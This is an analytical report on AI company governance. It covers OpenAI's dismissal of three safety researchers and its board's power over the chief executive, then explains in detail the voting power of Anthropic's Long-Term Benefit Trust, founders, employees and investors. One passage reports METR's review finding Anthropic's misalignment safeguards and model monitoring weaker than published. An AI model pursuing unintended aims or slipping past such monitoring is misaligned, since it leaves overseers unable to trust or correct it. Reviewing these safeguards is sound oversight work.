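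### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had parted with researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI said they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the break-in, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry.

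The researchers put their case in an open letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They argued that if people could be dismissed for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, their former colleagues would be afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

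OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also answered the letter with an internal memo (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). But it did not say publicly what the three researchers had shared or which rule they had broken.

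The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside investigator may still pass on something he should not, and a company that holds dangerous technical secrets has good reason to be strict about it. The main factual dispute is whether the rules were clear beforehand. OpenAI says they were. The researchers say people now have to guess what is allowed, and Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. An outsider cannot tell who is right without seeing the rules and the messages.

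The committee was well placed to find out, since it could have read both and its members must consider only the mission when they act on safety. It also had its own interest in the answer, because part-time directors learn about many dangers only if the staff who see them are willing to speak. Even if all three researchers had broken a legitimate rule, the committee could have reassured other staff by explaining the rule. It does not appear to have replied publicly to the researchers.

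### Whether the Foundation could dismiss a chief executive

The commercial company's board can dismiss Altman on its own. If it refuses, the Foundation can replace its members with people who will. If simple majorities are enough, the first route takes five of nine votes. The second takes six, because the Foundation's board has eleven members now that Christiano has joined. He and Kolter would therefore need to win over at least four directors who sit on both boards.

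In an interview for Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried warns that the Foundation's directors are, in his view, no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. He and his colleague Idan Reiter argue that people with the power to override investors for the sake of a mission can harm both the investors and the mission, as Fried thinks the old board did when it tried to remove Altman. Fried does not expect the present directors to do anything similar soon, but says that such arrangements have to work for decades.

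A new attempt to remove the chief executive would have some advantages over the first. The committee can routinely request company data, so its members could build and check a case without working in secret. They would also be on firmer legal ground, because the certificate of incorporation now requires directors to put the mission ahead of investors on safety matters. That requirement would help most if a chief executive had, for instance, hidden a failed safety test from the committee. A general loss of trust, the reason the old board gave, might not count as a safety matter.

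The financial pressure to reverse a chief executive's dismissal has grown greatly since 2023. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion, about ten times the valuation in the share sale that the 2023 dismissal disrupted. In August its finance chief told employees that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. Employees who own shares would again have a strong reason to want a popular chief executive back. They may be less united than in 2023, since Korbak and colleagues write that 394 of them signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development, although employees who want a slower pace could still want Altman to lead the company.

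The terms of the 2025 agreement may not last either. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

The committee can probably keep a modest delay in place, because nobody loses their job over a delay and employees have little reason to revolt. For a dismissal to last, much of the staff would have to accept it, and the directors would have only days to persuade them. To do so, they would need a successor who supported the decision and evidence they were willing to publish. Neither the Foundation's board nor its committee has yet shown that it is ready to explain itself in public, either over the break-in or over the researchers.

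## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors. Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, its trustees do not sit on the board of the company they oversee. They also do not run Anthropic or own shares in it. How far they can control its chief executive, Dario Amodei, depends on what the directors they choose are willing to do and on who can take the trustees' power away.

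### The 2023 design

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted its directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions might have consequences far beyond Anthropic. As a public benefit corporation, it could already weigh the public's interests against its shareholders', but shareholders still chose the directors. The company set up the trust so that people with no financial stake in it would also choose some directors.

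When Anthropic closed a funding round in 2023, it changed its charter to create Class T shares for the trust alone. These shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, recalled in a forum comment that Anthropic had promised the trust a majority of the board by September 2027. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026, before that deadline. Zinner's newsletter article lists a bot as co-author and should be read with some caution, but Stokel-Walker also gives the trust four seats.

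The trust can have the right to fill a board seat and still leave it empty. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026. The trust had still not replaced him in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). At that point, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders.

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four who were serving in October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher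 Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

These rules give the trustees a good deal of independence from the chief executive, who does not decide whether they stay. But nobody outside the trust votes on who joins it, and the founders helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement might help to preserve the company's mission, or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Their involvement does little for the trustees' standing, and people endangered by an Anthropic model have no say in choosing either the trustees or the chief executive.

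The trustees must also notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent but exempts companies that a single holder controls, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The notice gives one of the leaders whom the trust oversees a chance to object to a candidate before the trustees vote, though it does not give her a veto.

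The company had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions. The examples loops gives from the charter in force before the listing are transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), goes further and reports that the trust can block important decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the trustees block decisions through the directors they elect. Advance notice would give the trustees time to act, but they would still need enough votes on the board.

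### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for its stock market listing, on 26 October 2026. The statement divides the company's stock into five classes. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept the same classes on 2 November.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
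| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors, now four of seven | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
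| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each in a listing that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers can vote in the general election for three directors, but not for the four chosen by the trust. The founders can't vote for those four either, because their Class F shares give them a majority only in the general vote. The trust has no vote on general matters such as shareholders' proposals.

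The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* first reported the founders' special share in August, and said that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before. In September the company was asking shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites a count in which 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic is unusual because it had already given the Trust the power to elect a majority of its board.

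A company holds the Class F share, so no founder owns it personally. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the company's members as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote the share. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes.

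According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy, so they cannot order Anthropic to delay a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly, at least on paper. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were the directors Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board could insist on deciding, but if it did not, the trustees would have to persuade or replace its members, and by then the model might be in use.

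### If the trustees want a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees conclude that Amodei has exaggerated how close a rival is to justify a reckless release. They cannot dismiss him themselves, so they would have to ask the four directors they elect to propose his dismissal to the full board. Those directors owe their duties to the company, not to the trustees, so they may refuse. The trustees could then replace them, but the new directors would make their own assessment of the evidence and might also refuse.

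In October, the three directors from the general vote were Amodei, his sister and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of the company's preferred shares had elected before the listing. If the directors in those seats supported Amodei, the votes would fall as follows.

| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | 4 | 3 | Dismissed |
| All seven filled, but one of the trust's directors backs Amodei | 3 | 4 | He stays |
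| One trust seat vacant | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| One trust seat vacant and Amodei absent from the meeting | 3 | 2 | Dismissed |

With a full board, the trust's directors have a majority of one, so a single defection would end it. If they removed Amodei and one of them then had a change of mind, as Sutskever did at OpenAI, that would be enough to bring Amodei back, even if the other three held firm.

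A vacancy on the board makes it harder to dismiss the chief executive, because the vote can tie, and a tied motion fails. The charter that loops examined let the chief executive break ties if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. Anthropic has since adopted a new charter, and it is not clear whether it includes this rule. Amodei could hardly have used the rule to save his job, because a vote on his own dismissal is an obvious conflict of interest, but a tie would have kept him in his post without it.

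The rule would matter more in a dispute over a model. Under the old charter, if a trust seat was empty and the directors split three to three over postponing a release, the chief executive could cast the deciding vote, provided that nobody treated his interest in the company's success as a conflict. A leader in the AI race could therefore have the deciding vote on his own claim that racing was necessary.

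Dario Amodei might stay away from a meeting about his dismissal because of his conflict of interest. The trust's three remaining directors could then win by three votes to two. But Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the whole board to attend, which means four directors when the board has seven seats. If Daniela Amodei and Razavi also stayed away, the meeting could not go ahead.

The trustees could remedy this by filling the vacancy before calling a vote, but Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If that seat were the vacant one, and the founders or the existing board had to give the approval, Amodei's allies could reject the trust's candidates and leave it with three directors and no majority. A cautious trust would keep all four seats filled, since searching for a new director during a dispute would also warn Amodei that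 a vote might be coming.

### What a dismissed chief executive would keep

Dismissing Amodei as CEO would not remove him from the board. The trust can remove only the directors it elects, and Amodei was elected by the general vote, in which the founders have a majority. He could therefore vote on his successor. This would put him in a stronger position to attempt a return than Altman was in 2023, when he lost both his job and his board seat.

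Amodei would also keep his shares if he lost his job. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, although each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. He might keep those votes after losing his job, depending on his agreements with the charities.

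His part in the founders' 50.1 per cent is harder to determine. A founder can give away 98 per cent of his shares and still have a say in how Class F votes, but he might lose that say if he lost his job. According to Popular AI, the decision belongs to the "continuing founders". The term could mean those who still work at Anthropic or those who still belong to the company that holds the share. On the second reading, a chief executive dismissed for misleading the board would still be one of seven people deciding the vote that elects three directors.

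Even if he lost that voice, the support of four of the other six founders would be enough to re-elect him to the board each year. If they split three against three, the Class F share would follow the Class A vote, and ordinary shareholders would in effect decide whether he stayed. The trustees could not prevent any of this. They would have a lasting majority on the board, but the man they had removed might still be a director.

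### If founders and employees want to overrule the trust

An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. But loops found no such power in the charter that applied in early October. The charter allowed shareholders to convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. He concluded that any means of abolishing the trust without its consent must be in the separate trust agreement.

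Fried and Reiter, the critics of OpenAI's structure, argued that Anthropic's was better in one respect, because a supermajority of its investors could terminate the trust (Fortune, June 2026). Investors could then stop trustees who were harming both the company and its mission. But investors are most likely to want to end the trust when it has just cost them money, which may be when it is working as intended.

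The listing changed who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can do so if the employees join them. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E shares, which carry no financial rights and go only to employees who are not founders. The prospectus's cover describes Class E as voting on "certain limited matters" but does not list them or give the majorities required. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change without substantial agreement from several parties, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading.

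Before the listing, reports put the share of voting power that could remove the trust at 85 per cent. That figure described the old structure and may no longer apply. If the same threshold applied to today's general vote, shareholders could not remove the trust without the founders, because everyone else together has only 49.9 per cent. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 per cent of the Class A vote. But the employees' Class E shares have no part in the general vote, so the 85 per cent rule cannot be the one under which founders and employees act together.

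The new rule makes the founders' position stronger than the board alone suggests, whatever majority of employees it requires. The trust exists to check the founders, and although they cannot abolish it by themselves, they need to persuade only people who work for them, many of whom own shares in the company. A high threshold would protect the trust less than one might expect. About 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and Anthropic staff in a similar mood could meet almost any threshold. They could also act by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign.

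There are reasons to think they might not. Signing a public letter alongside colleagues is different from voting, especially if the ballot is secret. Anthropic's employees also know more about the company's models than most outsiders, and some publicly describe the dangers as grave. If the trustees went badly wrong, for example by electing directors who wanted to sell the company's most dangerous technology to a careless buyer, employees might be the first to notice. An override that needs employees' consent is a better safeguard than one the founders alone control. But the trust still depends on the goodwill of people inside the company, which the trustees would have to consider before dismissing a popular chief executive.

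Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's special Class T share. The stated aim, according to KSL, is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if somebody with no commitment to Anthropic's mission came to hold the share, the company's rules would require directors to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. But no independent body would choose those directors, which is roughly where the company stood before it created the trust.

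### If public shareholders object

Whether public shareholders want Anthropic to take fewer risks or make more profit, they cannot outvote its founders. If every Class A shareholder voted for a proposal and the founders voted their special share against it, the proposal would lose by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus's warning that buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

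Buying more Class A shares would not give public shareholders a majority, because all Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the vote. If Anthropic issued more, each share would carry a smaller part of that total. The founders also hold many of these shares. Seven founders with about 240 million each have nearly 1.7 billion, compared with the 1.127 billion that the company sold in the listing. Class A shareholders could therefore oppose the founders unanimously only if the founders voted against themselves.

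The largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, also have no general vote, because they hold Class N shares. According to Zinner, Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of the company's stock and Google 13.4 per cent, before a small dilution. If they sell their shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A and the buyer can vote, though only within the 49.9 per cent. Anthropic put another 847 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund.

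Anthropic's directors may weigh the public interest as well as shareholders' interests, so they could turn down a high takeover offer. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors would have had to accept Elon Musk's offer even if they had distrusted him, because the price was so high and they had a duty to shareholders. If Anthropic's directors refused such an offer, Class A shareholders could not force a sale or replace the board. They could win a vote only if the founders failed to agree among themselves. The Class F votes would then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and a simple majority of Class A would prevail. Even then, Class A shareholders would fill three of the seven board seats.

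This protects Anthropic's leaders equally from investors who want them to race harder and from those who think they are racing too hard, such as a pension fund worried about a catastrophe. A large enough group of shareholders may still sue the directors over how they have balanced competing interests, and any shareholder may sell their shares. Otherwise, public shareholders have very little say in how the company is run.

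### Who can enforce the trustees' duties

Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to act if the trustees fail. Under the 2023 agreement, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of shareholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. If those terms still apply, the founders may be among the few people who qualify, since together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Employees in general, the trust's critics and people endangered by Anthropic's models would not qualify.

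The company and large investors, who can enforce the trust's terms, might well sue trustees who exceeded their powers to delay a profitable model, but they have little reason to sue trustees who did too little. The people with the strongest interest in vigilant trustees cannot make them act, so the main protection against passive trustees is that the other trustees may be conscientious enough not to reappoint them.

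A lawsuit would also be difficult to win. The trust's purpose is to help ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its goals", and reasonable people could disagree about almost any balance. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Trustees who approved of a risky strategy could say they had weighed the danger against the technology's possible benefits. To rule against them, a court would probably have to find more definite wrongdoing, such as a trustee secretly holding shares.

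Outsiders could more easily judge the trustees if they could read the trust agreement that binds them. According to Bilanz, it was still undisclosed on 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus. loops had urged Anthropic to publish it, along with a separate voting agreement that, as far as outsiders could tell, might require the trust to choose its directors in a particular way. The prospectus has since made the rules on appointments, terms and board seats public, but it is unclear whether the 33 exhibits filed with it include the full trust agreement. A prospectus summary is useful, and Anthropic could face legal claims if it misled investors, but the details that decide a dispute are usually in the agreement itself.

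### When fewer than three founders remain

The founders' special share, Class F, ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely control Anthropic while they hold Class F, and the trust to run the company once enough of them have left.

Only Class A shareholders would then have the general vote, and they could elect three directors without anyone's permission, though not quickly. KSL reports that the board would divide at that point into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election in any year. Companies once widely used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers. It could also slow the trust down, because Delaware's default rule for such boards lets shareholders remove a director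 before the end of a term only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Unless Anthropic's charter makes an exception for the trust's directors, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace one who had merely disappointed them.

The founders' share could also end suddenly. If leaving Anthropic means leaving the company that holds Class F, five founders who resigned in protest at a dismissal would end their own majority 90 days later. They would have a strong reason to stay and contest the dismissal, since they could still elect three directors and try to win over the employees.

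## What the trust has done and whether it could resist investors and rivals

For much of 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had empty seats on Anthropic's board and among its own trustees. The people in the filled seats were distinguished, but they have left little public record of how they judge the company's leaders.

### Directors and trustees

Investors lost their board majority to the trust early because Anthropic raised so much money. Fried and Reiter explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that the charter at first let the trust elect one of five directors. The trust could elect two from May 2026, or sooner if the company had raised $5 billion, and three from May 2027, or sooner if it had raised $6 billion. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone.

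The trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, had joined them by April 2026. When Anthropic announced his appointment, Daniela Amodei said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience is useful because a drug company has to satisfy a regulator that its product is safe before selling it. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October.

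Accounts differ on who held the fourth seat. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei in April as a director chosen by the trust and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as one chosen by the shareholders. In October, loops listed them the other way round. The two may have exchanged seats in between, or one list may be wrong. If Fried and Reiter are right, the trust's majority was partly nominal that spring, because its directors would have needed Daniela Amodei's vote to outvote the others on dismissing the chief executive, who is her brother.

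The trustees themselves have changed even more than the directors.

| Trustee | Background | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | From 2023, gone by January 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | From 2023, gone by January 2026 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | From 2023, gone by January 2026 |
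| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | From 2023, gone by January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | In post by January 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics | Since October 2026 |

Only Shah has served throughout. After Cuéllar left in August, the trust had three members, so two people could have chosen most of Anthropic's board if the trust decided by majority. Stubbs filled one of the two vacancies in October, and the other remained open. Fried and Reiter report that the trustees consult Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, before they choose a new trustee, which lets Amodei influence who oversees him.

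In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees are strongest in the last three. Stubbs is a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and he should be good at weighing technical evidence. Kahn reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) that Daniela Amodei praised him for following the data "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". But nobody who joined after Christiano left has made a career in AI alignment. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees can hire advisers, but they may not always know which technical questions to ask them.

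### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar served for about seven months, then became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, working for the leaders he had been overseeing.

Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected what he did as a trustee, and he gave up his seat to take it. Anthropic may also gain from having an executive who has thought hard about the trust's purpose. But the trust lost a former judge, and his move showed the other trustees that they too might get a job at Anthropic. Trustees own no shares so that the company's success cannot enrich them, but it could enrich a trustee who left for a senior job there, which would normally be paid partly in shares. Trustees who hope for such a job have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it.

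Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave the trust would remove most of the temptation. Outsiders do not know what limits the trust agreement sets on later employment, but any such limits did not prevent this move.

### What the trustees have done in public

Besides choosing directors, the trustees advise the board and the company's leadership on AI's benefits and risks, according to Anthropic. There is little public evidence of such advice. The trustees reportedly encouraged a limited release of Mythos, one of the company's most capable models. If so, they gave their opinion early enough to affect the decision and did not need to replace any directors. But unless management had wanted a wider release, the episode does not show that the trustees could restrain it, and there is no public sign that management wanted one.

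The trustees also contributed a closing commentary of about two pages to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series. In the report, the company assesses its progress towards five aims, which range from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work".

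The commentary gives the trustees a regular opportunity to disagree with the company in public, though the company publishes the document and defined the aims they comment on. A yearly comment on the company's general progress cannot explain why the trustees supported a particular release or left a board seat empty for months. Decisions like these need their own public explanations, preferably soon after the trustees make them.

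The trustees are not known to have publicly disagreed with Anthropic's management. This is hard to interpret, because trustees who privately persuaded the company to be careful would look the same from outside as trustees who never pressed it.

### What the trustees can know

The best evidence of the difficulties the trustees face comes from METR, one of the research organisations that investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. In October 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of misalignment leading to catastrophic harm was low as of July.

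METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

This conclusion is reassuring but could soon go out of date. A safeguard that works may keep working when the next model arrives, but a lack of capability will not last at a company trying to make its models more capable. A trustee who read METR's reasons would want to know what would keep the risk low after the next round of training, while one who read only that the risk was low might approve of Anthropic's course for another year.

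METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for showing an outside reviewer material that made it look worse. It is not public whether the trustees saw the same examples. If they did not, they probably had too favourable a view of the monitoring.

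The trustees could not have done METR's work themselves. Most have demanding jobs elsewhere, and Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives the trust only a modest amount of money for its expenses. Under the charter in force last spring, the trust was entitled to only five days' notice of certain major transactions. But the trustees can read METR's findings and ask the directors they elected what the company has done in response. They could also refuse to re-elect those directors unless the company keeps giving outside reviewers access.

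Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, expects the stock market listing to help too. He told the Associated Press that Anthropic would release much more information because many more people would be asking questions, and that the incentive to be open might help as much as the formal structure. He is probably right that Anthropic would release more, but investors tend to ask about revenue and legal liability, and may not ask how well Anthropic monitors a model it has not yet released.

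### The Ben & Jerry's case

Critics of bodies like the trust usually worry that trustees will do too little. Nobody can measure the long-term benefit of humanity well enough to reward trustees for increasing it, and founders, investors, business partners and employees with shares all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter share this worry but argue that trustees may also do too much.

Fried and Reiter begin with a conflict built into Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies sell shares to investors who want a return, then let other people, whom Fried and Reiter call guardians, decide how much of that return to give up for a mission. Guardians choose their own successors and interpret the mission for themselves. They don't gain when the mission succeeds or answer to investors when it fails. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians may act in a way that both hurts investors and sets back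 the mission, and call this "double trouble". If guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, Fried and Reiter accept that the arrangement may be working as intended.

Outside AI, they know of only one example, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have a board of eleven, nine of whom would choose their own successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides mostly kept their quarrels private. By the board's account, it once persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory that the local economy depended on.

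In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Its independent directors believed that selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the company's values. At least six American states responded by ordering their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and Unilever's stock market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. The licensee, Avi Zinger, sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls for as long as he liked. This left the directors unable to end the sales. They sued Unilever twice, and in 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business.

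The case is a vivid warning, but some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Unilever published disappointing financial results at about the same time as the announcement, so the dispute cannot explain all of the fall in its value. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He was therefore not entirely an outsider, though his account may still be accurate.

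The directors failed partly because they had too little power, so their defeat also supports a different conclusion from the one Fried and Reiter draw. Unilever got round the directors by giving away the business they were trying to control. If they had been able to stop the transfer, the sales might have ended, whatever one thinks of that aim. Anthropic's trustees could fail in the same way if they started a dispute without enough power to win it.

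Fried and Reiter add that the Israeli-Palestinian conflict had little to do with Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainable farming and charitable giving. Trustees who objected to a dangerous AI model would have a much stronger case, because the stated purpose of the company they oversee is to develop AI responsibly.

Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI, where the directors dismissed Altman, but he returned and most of them left. Fried and Reiter point out that Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies, and think that OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. This is plausible, but both had serious complaints about Altman before the dismissal and might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always defeat their own purpose, and with only two cases they can show that it sometimes happens, but not how often.

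### The threat of removal

To guard against overreach, the designers of Anthropic's trust originally let a large majority of shareholders end it. Fried and Reiter call this rule a "kill switch" and are confident that it makes a crisis like those at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI less likely, but they do not know whether it explains why Anthropic has so far avoided one.

The switch could restrain the trustees even if nobody used it. Fried told Gioino that he expects them to back off if investors really dislike their plans, because "they don't want to be thrown out". If so, the trustees would give way in private, and the public would see only continued agreement.

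Fried and Reiter reply that investors are unlikely to remove the trustees when humanity really is in danger, because the investors might share the trustees' fears or be afraid of public criticism or government intervention. This is a reasonable answer if the danger is obvious, but METR's review suggests that it often will not be. If specialists who have seen confidential evidence can say only that the risk is probably low, shareholders will find it very hard to tell far-sighted trustees from unreasonable ones. The threat of removal is therefore strongest when the evidence is mixed, which is also when Anthropic most needs someone other than its chief executive to judge.

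Fried and Reiter wrote in May, before Anthropic published its prospectus. Since the listing, the founders and employees acting together appear best placed to overrule the trust, so they now pose a greater threat to it than outside investors do.

### Shares, votes and legal duties

Defenders of the trust can point out that its members own no shares, so they would lose nothing if a delayed model halved Anthropic's share price, whereas OpenAI's employees stood to lose a great deal in 2023. Trustees therefore have one less reason to give in, but that doesn't give them a reason to challenge the company. A trustee who never does so keeps a prestigious position and good relations with the company's leaders, and loses nothing personally if the company turns out to have been reckless.

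The founders' votes offer more protection, because investors who want Anthropic to move faster cannot outvote them. This makes the trust safer from investors than it looked when Fried and Reiter assessed it. KSL reports that Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But if the chief executive wants to race and the other founders agree with him, the founders' votes are an obstacle to the trustees.

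Although the trust nominally has four board seats, it elects only three directors freely, according to the Associated Press. It nominates the fourth, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control the committee. In a dispute with the founders, the trustees could therefore be sure of only three votes out of seven. Gadinis thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. Trustees who disagree with the directors must go to the effort of removing them, and even then, he warns, "they may not be able to remove a majority".

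Anthropic's purpose also has legal force, so its directors can delay a profitable model for safety's sake without automatically breaching their duty. But Fried and Reiter note that these directors never have to disregard investors and could always choose to put them first, while OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission in matters of safety. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

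Investors also have power over companies like Anthropic because those companies need their money. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, writing about OpenAI in 2023, predicted that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI requires such large investments. Fried and Reiter also cite earlier work in which he and Lucian Bebchuk argued that directors favour shareholders because shareholders appoint them and because their pay often depends on the share price. The trust removes the first reason for some of Anthropic's directors, but it doesn't reduce the company's need for cash.

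Anthropic is in a far better position to resist investors than OpenAI was in 2023, when the directors had no alternative to Microsoft. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. At $83 a share, the listing was worth roughly another $94 billion. However, Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at about $800 billion. Its cash and the proceeds of the listing would together cover less than a third of that, and the rest would have to come from sales or new investment.

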